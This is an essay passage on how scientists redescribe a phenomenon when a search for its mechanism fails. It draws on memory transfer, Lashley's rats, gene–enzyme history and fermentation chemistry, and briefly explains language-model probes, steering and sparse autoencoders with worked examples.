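# Redescribing a Phenomenon After a Failed Search for Its Mechanism

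## Phenomena, mechanisms and localization

In the philosophy of science, redescription is a deliberate change in how researchers describe the thing they are trying to explain. Some authors call it reconstituting, recharacterizing or reconceptualizing. It often happens after scientists search for the part of a system that performs some function, fail to find it, and conclude that they had described the function wrongly. Biochemists redescribed fermentation in this way, and linguists redescribed what it is to know a language. Researchers who study the insides of language models now face a similar choice, because their searches for a clean "truth" or "refusal" component have given mixed results.

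A search for a mechanism can fail because its question is badly put, as a case from the 1960s shows. The psychologist James McConnell trained flatworms to react to a light by pairing it with an electric shock. He then fed the trained worms to untrained ones and reported that these cannibals did better on their first day of training than cannibals that had eaten untrained worms. He described the result as learning that passes from one animal to another. Other laboratories tested the idea in mammals, and some researchers looked for the mechanism. In *Rip It Up and Start Again*, Colaço (2018) describes how the idea was abandoned. Some laboratories could not reproduce the learning in the worms. Other critics suspected that the procedure only made the worms more reactive and did not teach them to associate the light with the shock, in which case there was no memory of the right kind to transfer.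 By the end of the 1970s, most researchers agreed that memory transfer did not exist. Colaço finds no single error behind all the positive results. But the question "what carries the memory?" assumed that a memory had been transferred, and better biochemistry would not have corrected that assumption.

### Describing a behavior and taking a system apart

A phenomenon is a stable, repeatable behavior of a system that researchers want to explain. Researchers infer it from data, which are the readings that particular experiments produce. In McConnell's case, the data were counts of how often worms reacted, and the supposed phenomenon was the transfer of learning.

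A characterization is a description of a phenomenon. Colaço, drawing on the philosophers Carl Craver and Lindley Darden, includes in it both the features of the phenomenon and the conditions that bear on it. Precipitating conditions bring the phenomenon about, and inhibiting conditions block it. In yeast fermentation, for example, the feature of interest is that the cells turn sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) write in *Explanation* that yeast ferments only when glucose and ADP (a molecule that cells convert into their energy carrier, ATP) are available and oxygen is not. Glucose and ADP are therefore precipitating conditions, and oxygen is an inhibiting one. This characterization is a little too simple, because brewer's yeast with plenty of glucose will also ferment in air. A brewer could find that out and correct the description without knowing anything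 about what goes on inside the cell, because characterizing a phenomenon is a separate task from explaining it.

A mechanism explains a phenomenon. It consists of parts whose organized activities are responsible for that phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a similar definition as the common core of many rival ones. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's example is the heart. Its four chambers contract and relax, and its four valves stop blood from running backward. The same chambers and valves in a dish would not be a mechanism for pumping, because the heart pumps only when these activities happen in the right places and in the right order.

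To find a mechanism, researchers decompose the system, which means taking it apart physically or on paper. Functional decomposition divides what the system does into simpler operations, as when a biochemist describes the conversion of sugar as a chain of single reactions. Structural decomposition divides the system itself into parts. Not every division is useful. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note, using an example from Craver, that one could dice a cell into tiny cubes, but the cubes would not individually do anything that helps explain the cell's behavior.

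Localization means assigning an operation to a particular part of a mechanism. For example, cell biologists localized the stages of respiration, the process by which cells harvest energy from food. They placed the first stage in the fluid of the cell, the next in the interior of the mitochondrion (a small body within the cell), and the last in the folds of the mitochondrion's inner membrane.

A successful match of this kind supports both the operation and the part, and a failure to match can count against either. For decades biologists did not know what the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained cells, was for, and many suspected that the staining had produced it. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it had, and showed that they could make similar-looking structures from materials much like those in the stained preparations. Palade later found that newly made proteins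 travel to the Golgi region, where the cell concentrates them into packets for secretion, and serious doubt about the structure ended. In this case biologists had found a real part but did not know its operation. Redescription becomes tempting in the opposite case, when researchers have an operation in mind, can find no part that performs it, and begin to doubt the operation.

A "part" can be scattered across a system, as Bechtel and Richardson allow for functional units in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, which opens their book *Discovering Complexity* (1993). Finding an operation spread over many locations is therefore not in itself a failure to localize it.

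### Three ways a search can come out

Bechtel and Richardson distinguish three results, and research on language in the brain provides examples of the two simpler ones. In simple localization, one part does the whole job. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, cites Paul Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to one area in the frontal cortex. In complex localization, several parts each do some of the job, and their combined work produces the behavior. Carl Wernicke took this approach in 1874, when he separated several language tasks and assigned them to different areas.

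In an integrated system, the parts affect one another so much that what each one does depends on what the others are doing. Bechtel's example is the macaque's visual system. A 1991 map of it has 32 brain regions and roughly 300 connections among them, about a third of the number possible. Most of these connections run in both directions.

Integration comes in degrees and is easy to overstate. Bechtel points out that the regions in the macaque map still seem to specialize, some in color, others in shape or movement. They are only partly independent, but that is enough for a researcher to say something about what each contributes. In the most integrated systems, nobody can assign a fixed contribution to any part, because no part has a function that makes sense apart from the rest.

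Interaction also makes a system much harder to describe. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, in which a population has six genes, each in two versions. If the genes pass to offspring independently, a researcher can describe the population with six numbers, the frequency of one version of each gene. If the genes are linked, the researcher has to track the frequency of every combination. There are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and since their frequencies must add up to one, that takes 63 numbers. With ten genes, the researcher needs 10 numbers if they are independent and 1,023 if they are linked. Researchers therefore tend to start by assuming that the parts barely interact, whether or not they have reason to believe it. Bechtel and Richardson defend this habit. They argue that "failures of localization can be as revealing as successes," because although the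 assumption of a single responsible part seldom survives, researchers learn from the way it fails which influences they had left out.

### Why the description comes first

Researchers must characterize a phenomenon before they can search for its mechanism, because the characterization gives the search its target. A mechanism is always a mechanism *of* some phenomenon, and according to Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, a mechanism contains only the parts and activities that matter to its phenomenon. The way researchers characterize the phenomenon therefore determines what they will count as part of the mechanism.

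In the heart, for example, the muscle of the chambers is central if the phenomenon is the pumping of blood, and the noise of the valves is a by-product. If the phenomenon is instead the double thump that a doctor hears through a stethoscope, the vibration set off by the closing valves becomes central, as does the chest wall, which carries the sound but has no place in an account of pumping. No inspection of the tissue, however fine, would show where the mechanism stops until someone had said which behavior it was supposed to explain.

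People choose which phenomena interest them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. But the phenomenon has to exist, and once someone has picked it out, the facts determine which parts are relevant to it.

A wrong description of a phenomenon can lead competent researchers to look for its mechanism in the wrong place. It can also produce a false success, which is probably worse. Bechtel and Richardson repeat a warning from the psychologist Richard Gregory about a radio that starts to hum when someone removes a resistor. An investigator who has described the radio as a device that keeps hum down will conclude that the resistor is the hum-suppressor. The effect is repeatable and specific, but the resistor has some ordinary function in the circuit, such as limiting a current, and the hum is what the remaining parts do without it. Any method that infers a part's function from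 the effects of removing or damaging it is open to this error, and so are methods that stimulate a part and look for an increase in some effect.

Researchers start from a provisional description of the phenomenon, because they can't wait for a perfect one, and revise it as they go. Philosophers disagree about how far a discovery about the mechanism's parts can by itself justify a revision.

### Tools for looking inside a language model

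A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, the network has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. In large models, each list contains thousands of numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to show how the main tools work.

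Suppose that at some layer the sentence "Paris is in France" produces the activation (3, 1), and "Paris is in Spain" produces (1, 0.5). A direction is a line in this space along which some property seems to vary. Take the direction *d* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. To see how far an activation lies along *d*, multiply the matching numbers and add:

- France: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6
- Spain: 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0

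If true sentences in general score high and false ones low, *d* looks like a direction for truth.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations in this way. The researcher collects many sentences, labels each one true or false, and uses a training procedure to find the direction and cutoff that best separate the two groups. Here the rule might be "above 1.8, call it true." The characterization enters through the labels. If every true sentence in the collection is also familiar, the procedure may return a direction for familiarity, and the probe will still score well on that collection.

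Steering changes the activation and then lets the network continue its computation. Adding 2*d* to the Spain activation gives (1, 0.5) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2.2, 2.1), which raises its score along *d* from 1.0 to 3.0. The researcher then checks whether the model's output has changed, for instance whether it now treats the sentence as true. The researcher can also remove a direction. Subtracting 2.6*d* from the France activation leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a score of zero along *d*. Adding and removing a direction correspond to the physiologist's stimulation and damage experiments.

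A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but a researcher has to intervene to show that the network uses it. For example, if all the later layers responded only to the first of the two numbers, a probe that read only the second would still classify both sentences correctly, because that number differs between them (1 against 0.5). Yet changing the second number to any other value would not affect the output.

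The results of interventions also need careful interpretation. In this imaginary network, steering along *d* would change the output, because a push of 2 along *d* raises the first number by 1.2. A researcher who attributed this change to the whole of *d* would be partly wrong, much as Gregory's investigator was wrong about the resistor. In both cases the effect is real, but the description of what produced it is inaccurate.

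Probes and steering usually begin with a property the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that instead learns a large set of features, each with its own direction, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Suppose the set contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could rebuild it from 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or from 2 of the third alone. In a common version, training penalizes both rebuilding errors and total feature activity. That total is 2.8 for the pair and 2 for the single feature, so training favors the single feature.

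Researchers name a feature after looking at the texts on which it is active, without labeling anything as true or false beforehand. They can get this description wrong, just as they can one chosen at the start. Even if the name is convincing, only an intervention can test whether the network uses the feature, as with a successful probe.

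## Responses to a failed search for a component

Sometimes a researcher repeatedly intervenes on a system without finding a part responsible for the phenomenon. Between the 1920s and 1950, the American psychologist Karl Lashley looked for a place in the rat's brain that stores a habit, but never found one. He taught rats to run mazes, cut out pieces of their cortex (the brain's outer layer), and tested them again. The rats got worse, but how much worse depended mainly on how much tissue he had removed and very little on where he had removed it.

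### What a failed search refutes

Lashley had reason to expect success only if four things were true:

- He had described the phenomenon correctly, as the use of a single stored habit.
- The behavior divided into the operations he assumed, so that storing the habit was a separate job from seeing the maze or moving through it.
- Some part of the cortex did the storing.
- His method would have detected that part, because cutting it out would have wiped out the habit.

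If all four were true, he should have found the spot. He didn't, so at least one was false, but he could not tell which from the failure alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics in 1906, arguing that an experiment never tests one hypothesis by itself, because the prediction also depends on the experimenter's other assumptions.

Each of Lashley's assumptions was open to doubt. His method would have missed a memory store below the cortex, or one that existed in several copies. Perhaps no single part stored the memory. Lashley came to believe something like this, that within wide areas of cortex any region could stand in for any other. Perhaps storage was not a separate operation, because the tissue that perceives a maze also remembers it. Or perhaps "the maze habit" was a bad description. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements,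 so it may have several habits and fall back on the others when it loses one.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Richard Thompson and his colleagues succeeded with a much narrower behavior. They taught rabbits to blink at a tone that came just before a puff of air to the eye. When they destroyed a small region of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, the rabbits stopped blinking at the tone but still blinked at the puff. Lashley's choice of behavior may explain his failure, but Thompson's group also changed the animal and the part of the brain they searched, so their success doesn't show which assumption was false for rats in mazes.

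A failed search makes each of the four assumptions less likely to be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a researcher is initially 90 percent sure of the description, 80 percent sure of the division into operations, 80 percent sure that some part does the job, and 60 percent sure of the method. If the four assumptions are independent and the search succeeds only if all of them hold, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.35, and the chance of failure is about 0.65. After a failure, the probability that the method was inadequate rises from 0.40 to 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.61, while the probability that the description was wrong rises only from 0.10 to about 0.15.

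If the researcher had first tried the method on a system with a known part, found the part, and become 95 percent sure of the method, the same failure would leave only an 11 percent chance that the method was at fault. There would be a 22 percent chance that the description was wrong, a 44 percent chance that the division was wrong, and a 44 percent chance that the part did not exist. These figures add up to more than 100 percent because several assumptions can be false at once. Real assumptions are not independent, since someone who has misdescribed a behavior will probably divide it wrongly too. Still, a failed search counts against a description only to the extent that the researcher has other grounds for trusting the method, the division and the existence of a part.

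### Four responses

The most conservative response is to blame the method and improve it. Lashley could have cut deeper, or removed several regions at once. This response is often right, but someone can always imagine a better method, so a researcher who keeps blaming the method makes the description of the phenomenon immune to evidence.

Researchers can instead keep the description and accept that the operation is distributed over many parts, or that the system is integrated and none of its parts has a fixed function. They would do well to first check for a milder mistake, which Bechtel and Richardson call false localization in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*. In false localization, the system does have parts with their own functions, but the researcher has picked the wrong parts and functions, or looked at the wrong level, and needs to decompose the system differently.

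The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought that systems without separable parts would be rare in nature, and Bechtel and Richardson retell his parable of two watchmakers. Both make watches with 1,000 parts. One builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. The other's watch holds together only once all 1,000 parts are in place. Customers keep interrupting, and each time the unfinished piece falls apart. If the chance of an interruption is 1% as each part is added, the watchmaker who works without units finishes about one attempt in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004), while his rival finishes about nine out of ten of the units he starts (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if they consist of stable and fairly independent units.

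Bechtel and Richardson reply, following the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt, that Simon's argument concerns how systems begin. Once the parts are together, they can specialize and come to depend on one another. Mitochondria, for example, descend from organisms that lived on their own, but nobody could now understand how they work without considering the rest of the cell. Because a system with a modular origin can still resist decomposition today, Simon's argument gives researchers a reason to try decomposition first but much less reason to insist on it after it fails.

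Redescribing the phenomenon means giving up the first of Lashley's assumptions. For example, someone could redescribe what Lashley's rats had learned as a visual habit, a smell habit and so on, instead of "the maze habit".

Finally, researchers can give up on mechanistic explanation. According to *Discovering Complexity*, researchers have classically done this when a system does not seem decomposable, settling for an accurate description of the phenomenon. In Lashley's case, that might be a formula for how much a rat's performance drops with each gram of cortex it loses. The book also describes a newer alternative that came with better mathematical modeling, in which researchers explain the behavior through the interactions of many simple components without assigning a function to any one of them. This approach gives up localization but is still mechanistic, because it explains the behavior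 in terms of parts.

These responses can be combined. In one case from the history of genetics, biologists redescribed a phenomenon and accepted a more complex mechanism at the same time. Choosing well among the responses takes evidence beyond the failed search.

### What counts as a redescription

A change counts as a redescription only if it is deliberate and alters the features or conditions in the characterization of the phenomenon. A useful test is whether some possible case would count as an instance of the phenomenon under one description but not the other.

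By this test, renaming is not redescription, since a doctor who writes "myocardial infarction" instead of "heart attack" picks out the same events. A description can also change while the name stays the same, which is easier to miss. In 1989 biologists proposed that kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibers inside cells, walks "hand over hand." They meant that its two heads coordinate so that at least one always holds on to the fiber. A molecule that moved like an inchworm, with the same head always in front, would also have fit that description. Experiments in 2002 and 2003 distinguished the two, and biologists now use "hand over hand" to mean that the heads take turns in front, with a slightly uneven gait. A failed search for a part did not prompt this change, because the experiments tested how the molecule moves, not what inside it produces the movement.

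Finding a new location for the same function is not redescription either. Aristotle thought the heart was the center of sensation, and later Greek physicians argued for the brain. They disagreed about which organ was responsible but were trying to explain the same ability.

Whether a new account counts as a redescription also depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. A new account of kinesin's walk is a redescription for a biologist who studies kinesin, because the walk is the phenomenon. For a biologist who wants to know how nerve cells move supplies along their length, the walk is an operation within the mechanism, so the new account only revises a step in an explanation. Redescription is deliberate, so the term does not cover an unnoticed target shift, in which researchers end up explaining a different phenomenon from the one they first asked about while believing that it is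 the same.

### Splitting and merging

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville tried to stop a young man's epileptic seizures by removing most of the hippocampus and some neighboring tissue from both sides of the brain. Afterward the patient, whom researchers called H.M., could hold a number in mind by repeating it, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. The psychologist Brenda Milner then asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days of practice and kept the improvement from one day to the next, though each day he had no memory of having done the task.

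H.M. could no longer remember events but could still learn a skill. This is a dissociation, in which one ability changes while another stays the same. Researchers who had spoken of memory as one ability came to describe it as at least two. A search for a single seat of memory was therefore bound to give mixed results.

A single dissociation doesn't settle whether memory should be split, because mirror tracing might just be easier than recalling events, and perhaps one damaged memory system could still manage the easier task. To rule this out, researchers need patients with the opposite pattern. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and her colleagues reported that patients with Parkinson's disease were poor at gradually learning to predict an outcome from uncertain cues, but remembered the training sessions well. Amnesic patients learned to make the predictions but remembered little about the sessions.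 Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, so the case for splitting memory is much stronger than it was with H.M. alone.

Splitting corrects what Craver and Darden call a lumping error, in which researchers treat two or more separable phenomena as one. According to Craver, researchers discover such an error when they find that two different mechanisms produce a phenomenon they had attributed to a single mechanism. The opposite mistake is a splitting error, in which researchers treat one phenomenon as several, and they correct it by merging.

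Tuberculosis is an example of merging. Physicians long had separate names for consumption, which wastes the lungs, and scrofula, which swells the glands of the neck. Some had suspected a connection, and in 1882 Robert Koch reported finding the same bacterium in both. Physicians now classify them as one disease in different organs. Merging usually happens after two searches find the same thing, so it is less often a response to failure than splitting is.

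Talk of errors suggests that there is a right number of phenomena to discover. Philosophers disagree about whether a difference in mechanism is enough to show that researchers have the number wrong.

### Adding a condition

Newborn babies make stepping movements when someone holds them upright with their feet on a surface. Most stop after a couple of months. Researchers described this as the disappearance of a reflex and thought the maturing brain came to suppress it. In 1984 the psychologist Esther Thelen and her colleagues found that babies held upright stepped more when their legs were in water and less when small weights were added to their legs. Babies' legs gain fat quickly in the first months, and the muscles take time to become strong enough to lift the extra weight.

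The old description had left out an inhibiting condition, which was that the legs could be too heavy for the muscles to lift. "Babies stop stepping at two months" had to become something like "babies stop stepping when their legs get too heavy for them, unless something supports the weight." The features of the behavior stayed the same. Nothing had switched the reflex off in these babies, so anyone looking in the brain for something that had might have searched for a long time.

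Researchers often need to redescribe a phenomenon in this way when they fail to reproduce a result. Colaço argues that if they recreate the reported conditions and do not get the reported result, the characterization of the phenomenon has probably left out something that causes or prevents it.

### Changing what the system is said to do

In genetics, researchers redescribed a phenomenon more thoroughly, by changing what they took a part of the system to be responsible for. Early geneticists described heredity as the passing on of visible characters. They explained, for example, why some fruit flies have purple eyes, a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics*. The natural hope of matching each character with a gene failed because dozens of genes affect the color of a fly's eyes, and many single genes affect several characters.

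The eighth chapter of *Discovering Complexity*, "Reconstituting the Phenomena," uses the history of genetics to show how scientists come to redescribe what they are explaining. The chapter moves from classical genetics, through the genetics of development, to the idea of "one gene, one enzyme" (an enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction). According to Bechtel and Richardson, biologists could not explain the inheritance of visible characters by single genes, because many genes in a complex organization produce each character. In the middle of the twentieth century, biologists therefore replaced the visible character with the enzyme as the basic unit that a gene accounts for, while keeping the idea that a single gene is responsible for a single thing.

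Two sets of experiments did much to bring this about. In the mid-1930s, George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi worked with two strains of fruit fly, vermilion and cinnabar. Both have bright red eyes, because they lack a brown pigment that makes a normal fly's eyes darker. Beadle and Ephrussi took the tissue that would grow into an eye from one larva and implanted it in another, where it grew into an extra eye. The results were as follows:

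| Eye tissue from | Implanted in | Color of the extra eye |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vermilion | normal fly | normal |
| cinnabar | normal fly | normal |
| vermilion | cinnabar fly | normal |
| cinnabar | vermilion fly | bright red |

The top two rows show that a normal host supplies something the mutant tissue can't make. The bottom two show that it is not the same thing in both strains, since each mutant would then be equally useless to the other. The pattern makes sense if the fly makes its brown pigment in a series of steps:

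starting material → substance A → substance B → brown pigment

A vermilion fly can't make A, so it has no B either. A cinnabar fly makes A but can't turn it into B. Vermilion tissue in a cinnabar host therefore receives A and carries out the remaining steps itself, while cinnabar tissue in a vermilion host gets none of the B it needs. On this picture, each gene controls one chemical step and the color depends on the whole series, so neither is simply a gene "for" an eye color.

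Beadle then began working with the biochemist Edward Tatum on a bread mold, this time starting from chemistry. They damaged the mold's genes with x-rays, grew the offspring on rich food, and looked for strains that could no longer live on a bare diet. In 1941 they reported a strain that would grow on the bare diet only if they added vitamin B6, and they traced the defect to a single gene. As Bechtel and Richardson note, damaging genes with x-rays follows the same logic as removing pieces of brain, and so it carries the risk illustrated by Gregory's radio, of mistaking the effect of the damage for the function of the part. A mold might stop growing for almost any reason, but Beadle and Tatum also restored growth by supplying one particular substance, which showed that the fault lay in how the mold made that substance.

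"One gene, one character" was false, so biologists looked for something else that each gene might control, and proposed the enzyme. This new description could be tested and found wrong, because biochemists could isolate enzymes and measure their activity without knowing anything about heredity. If "enzyme" had been only a label for whatever a gene turns out to control, a skeptic could fairly complain that biologists had rescued a failed idea by redefining it. The new description was wrong in some cases. Some proteins consist of several chains that different genes specify, and some genes produce RNA that the cell never turns into protein.

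Biologists redescribed what a single gene does, but people still want to know why a fly has purple eyes. The answer now involves many genes, their enzymes, and the way the reactions fit together, and biologists accepted this complex mechanism for the visible character.

The idea had also been available for a long time. Around the start of the twentieth century, the physician Archibald Garrod studied patients with alkaptonuria, a condition that turns urine black, and connected its Mendelian inheritance with a fault in the body's chemistry. Gabel and Allchin, in *Archibald Garrod & the Black Urine Disease*, write that geneticists largely failed to appreciate this work for several decades, and that Beadle later praised it as an early statement of "one gene, one enzyme." A better description can evidently go unused until researchers can do experiments with it.

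### Finer parts and greater abstraction

Beadle's work moved the target of explanation from a trait of the whole fly down to one reaction in its chemistry. Kronfeldner (2015), in *Reconstituting Phenomena*, distinguishes this from a move upward. When a phenomenon has too many interacting causes, scientists can move down to a part that is simpler to explain, or up to a more abstract phenomenon, such as a difference between cases, that lets them ignore much of the detail.

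Height illustrates the upward move. A particular woman's height depends on her genes, food, illnesses and much else, and these causes interact. So in general, there is no answer to how many of her centimeters came from her genes, just as there is no answer to how much of the area of a 3-by-4-meter room is due to its width. But if two rooms are both 4 meters long, and one is 3 meters wide and the other 5, their areas are 12 and 20 square meters, and the whole difference of 8 is due to width. Likewise, researchers who can't divide up one person's height may still be able to explain much of the average height difference between men and women by a difference in genes.

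Kronfeldner sees phenomena as moving targets that scientists adapt to the perspective they prefer. On this view, scientists can redescribe a phenomenon without having found an error in their earlier description. For example, a geneticist who switches from explaining one person's height to explaining an average difference in height has chosen a question she can answer with the kind of cause she prefers.

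There is nothing wrong with changing the question as long as the researcher says so. But she or her readers may mistake the answer to the new question for an answer to the old one. An explanation of why men are taller on average does very little to explain why a particular man is short. Redescribing a phenomenon at a lower level can mislead in the same way. Someone who has explained one reaction in a fly's eye may believe they have explained the eye's color.

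### Rejecting the phenomenon

The most drastic change researchers can make to a description is to conclude that nothing fits it, as happened with memory transfer. In one of several challenges to McConnell's flatworm experiments, researchers fed cannibal worms on worms that had received shocks but no training. As Colaço recounts, these cannibals also became more responsive to light, so the effect did not require a memory in the worm they had eaten.

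Other laboratories had meanwhile moved on to rats, which nobody doubted could learn. In 1965 Allan Jacobson's group trained rats to go to a food bowl when they heard a click, then injected material from their brains into untrained rats. These rats went to the bowl at the click more often than rats given material from untrained donors. Frank Rosenblatt's group got a similar result but found that the injection seemed to work on only some rats.

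Ejnar Fjerdingstad's group trained donors to prefer either light or darkness and found the opposite of the expected effect. Rats given material from light-trained donors learned to prefer darkness faster, and vice versa. Three years later the group tightened its procedure and got the same reversal.

In 1966 researchers from several laboratories reported 18 failed attempts to repeat Jacobson's result. They still wanted the work to continue, because failures are common early on, when nobody yet knows which variables matter. This argument was reasonable in 1966, and it amounts to a call for better methods or for a description that specifies more conditions. But supporters never worked out those conditions. Colaço notes that they did not test whether transfer happened only in certain animals or with certain kinds of training. They were also unwilling to describe the phenomenon more loosely, as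 an effect that might not involve memory.

Research on memory transfer failed because the effect was unreliable, not because its mechanism was unknown. Rosenblatt was convinced that the effect was real, though he admitted that he had no idea how it worked. Georges Ungar identified a possible component. He trained about 4,000 rats and mice to avoid the dark and isolated from their brains a peptide (a short chain of the units that make up proteins) that he believed carried the memory. He published the result in 1972 alongside a commentary by the reviewer Walter Stewart, who thought Ungar's conclusions were more likely false than true and wanted other laboratories to repeat the test. Neither Ungar nor anyone else could produce the effect consistently, and a supporter of the research later wrote that this, rather than confusion about the chemistry, had damaged its credibility.

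The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch argue that nobody ever disproved memory transfer. Each critical paper applied to only some of the experiments. Doubts about the worm experiments did not apply to the rat experiments, and the failures to repeat Jacobson's work did not apply to Ungar's, because Ungar prepared his extracts differently. In their view, scientists gave up because they got tired of the subject, had more interesting things to do, and no longer trusted the main experimenters.

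Colaço agrees that no single criticism covered everything, but he thinks the rejection was justified anyway. The critics used what he calls a defeater strategy. A defeater, a term he takes from the philosopher John Pollock, breaks the link between a piece of evidence and the conclusion drawn from it. If an object looks red and I then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its looking red no longer gives me a reason to think it is red, though I haven't learned that it isn't. Critics did this to the memory transfer experiments one by one, by failing to repeat some results and pointing to alternative causes for others, until every result had been defeated.

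I find Colaço's argument more convincing, but it supports a limited conclusion. Someone who accepts a phenomenon only because of certain experiments should stop accepting it when those experiments are no longer good evidence for it, whether or not they all share the same flaw. This does not show that no such phenomenon exists. Colaço grants that it would not be unscientific to look again if the search used new experiments, and he expects that any transfer effect researchers found would need a very different description.

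## Fermentation: from a chemical conversion to a way of capturing energy

Between 1789 and 1941, scientists described fermentation in several quite different ways. Its existence was not in question, as that of memory transfer was, because anyone with yeast and sugar can watch it bubble. Some of the changes in description concerned fermentation itself, and others concerned only the steps within it. Failed searches contributed to these changes, but less than it might seem.

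### A chemical change or an act of living yeast

In 1789 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier described fermentation as a redistribution of elements. He drew up a balance sheet of the carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in the sugar and in its products, and concluded that the sugar splits into two parts, one of which takes oxygen from the other. The part that gains oxygen leaves as carbon dioxide, and the part that loses it becomes alcohol. The biochemist Harden (1914), in *Alcoholic Fermentation*, points out that Lavoisier's measurements were poor. He found 26.8 pounds of carbon in a quantity of sugar that really contained 40.4, and reached a nearly correct result only because his errors canceled out. The modern equation for glucose, a simple sugar, is:

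C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

The carbon dioxide ends up with four of the six oxygen atoms but only two of the six carbon atoms, much as Lavoisier thought.

Lavoisier did not say what makes the sugar change. In the 1830s three researchers independently concluded that yeast is alive, and by 1860 Louis Pasteur had found that yeast grew whenever sugar fermented. He also found that only about 95 percent of the sugar became alcohol and carbon dioxide. The rest went into glycerol, succinic acid, and yeast material such as cellulose. Pasteur concluded that fermentation begins and ends with the life of the yeast, which added a precipitating condition to Lavoisier's description. He admitted he had no idea how the yeast breaks down the sugar. The German chemist Justus Liebig replied that Pasteur's "physiological act" was what needed explaining.

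Other chemists suspected that yeast cells make a substance that ferments sugar, and they tried to extract it. In 1846 one of them ground a gram of yeast for an hour, added it to sugar, and got no gas. Pasteur tried grinding and freezing the cells and also failed. In 1879 the botanist Carl Nägeli based a theory on these failures, arguing that only living matter could pass on the molecular motion that breaks up sugar.

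The failures were due to the method. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand and a fine powdery earth, pressed out the juice, and added sugar to preserve it for animal experiments. The juice fermented the sugar, even after he filtered it or added chloroform, but not after he heated it to 50°C. Buchner concluded that a dissolved substance was responsible and named this enzyme zymase. Harden suspects that Pasteur was unlucky in his choice of yeast, since chemists later could not get an active extract from the yeast of a Paris brewery.

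Buchner found that cell-free yeast juice could turn sugar into alcohol, and his description of fermentation dropped Pasteur's condition that living cells be present. This redescription came from a successful search. The earlier failures were evidence of how hard it is to break open a yeast cell without ruining its contents, but Nägeli had treated them as evidence about fermentation itself.

### One enzyme turns into many

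Buchner took fermentation to be a single reaction carried out by a single enzyme, zymase. This is about as simple as localization can get, and the view did not last long. Harden and Young (1906), in *The alcoholic ferment of yeast-juice. Part II*, reported that the juice also needs a second substance, which they called the coferment, that survives boiling and passes through a membrane that holds back zymase. The juice needed phosphate as well.

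Biochemists responded by looking for several parts instead of one. They kept Lavoisier's description of the whole process but began to think of it as a chain of reactions, so they needed to identify the substances formed between sugar and alcohol. Natural candidates were the compounds that chemists had already obtained by breaking down glucose with alkalis, which had three carbon atoms, half as many as glucose.

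To test a candidate intermediate, researchers added it to yeast or yeast juice and measured how fast it turned into alcohol and carbon dioxide. The chemist Arthur Slator explained the reasoning for lactic acid, which Buchner had proposed as an intermediate. If yeast first turns sugar into lactic acid and then turns lactic acid into alcohol, the second step has to keep up with the first, or lactic acid will accumulate. So yeast should ferment lactic acid at least as fast as sugar. Living yeast did not ferment lactic acid at all, and Buchner gave up the idea.

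Other candidates gave less tidy results. In one experiment that Harden describes, the chemist Alexander Lebedeff added 0.2 grams of each substance to 20 cubic centimeters of yeast extract. In the first six hours, he got these amounts of carbon dioxide:

| Substance | Carbon dioxide (grams) |
| --- | --- |
| cane sugar | 0.050 |
| dihydroxyacetone | 0.042 |
| glyceraldehyde | 0.008 |

The last two, glyceraldehyde and dihydroxyacetone, are three-carbon compounds. Glyceraldehyde fermented slowly, but this is hard to interpret because it also poisons the enzymes at higher concentrations. Dihydroxyacetone fermented well, but Harden thought the extract was probably turning it back into sugar first.

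With this many possible excuses, researchers could and did apply the test selectively. Bechtel's *Building Interlevel Theories* describes the scheme that Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed in the 1910s, which most biochemists accepted for about twenty years. Its central intermediate was methylglyoxal, another three-carbon compound. Living yeast could not ferment methylglyoxal, but supporters of the scheme wrongly kept it in the pathway, saying that the failure was an artifact of adding it from outside instead of letting the cell produce it. Meanwhile, Harden and Young wrongly excluded a sugar phosphate from the main pathway because it fermented too slowly.

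### Bechtel's diagnosis

Bechtel (2005), in *Mental Mechanisms*, argues that researchers had trouble explaining fermentation because they described its component operations at the wrong level. Lavoisier's level, that of elements, was too low. Glucose is C₆H₁₂O₆, while lactic acid, glyceraldehyde and dihydroxyacetone are all C₃H₆O₃. Counting the atoms of each element would therefore show no change when one molecule of glucose became two molecules of any of these compounds, and would not distinguish the three from each other.

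Researchers who asked whether an intermediate "ferments" were asking at too high a level, because fermentation is what the whole system does. Bechtel objects that they used the word for the whole to describe its parts. He points out that the operations inside a mechanism usually differ in kind from the behavior they produce, which is why the mechanism can explain that behavior. If each step were a small fermentation, the steps would not explain fermentation.

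The useful level was in between. Organic chemists had found that molecules contain groups of atoms that reactions add, remove or move as units. The end of the pathway, which turns pyruvic acid into alcohol, is an example:

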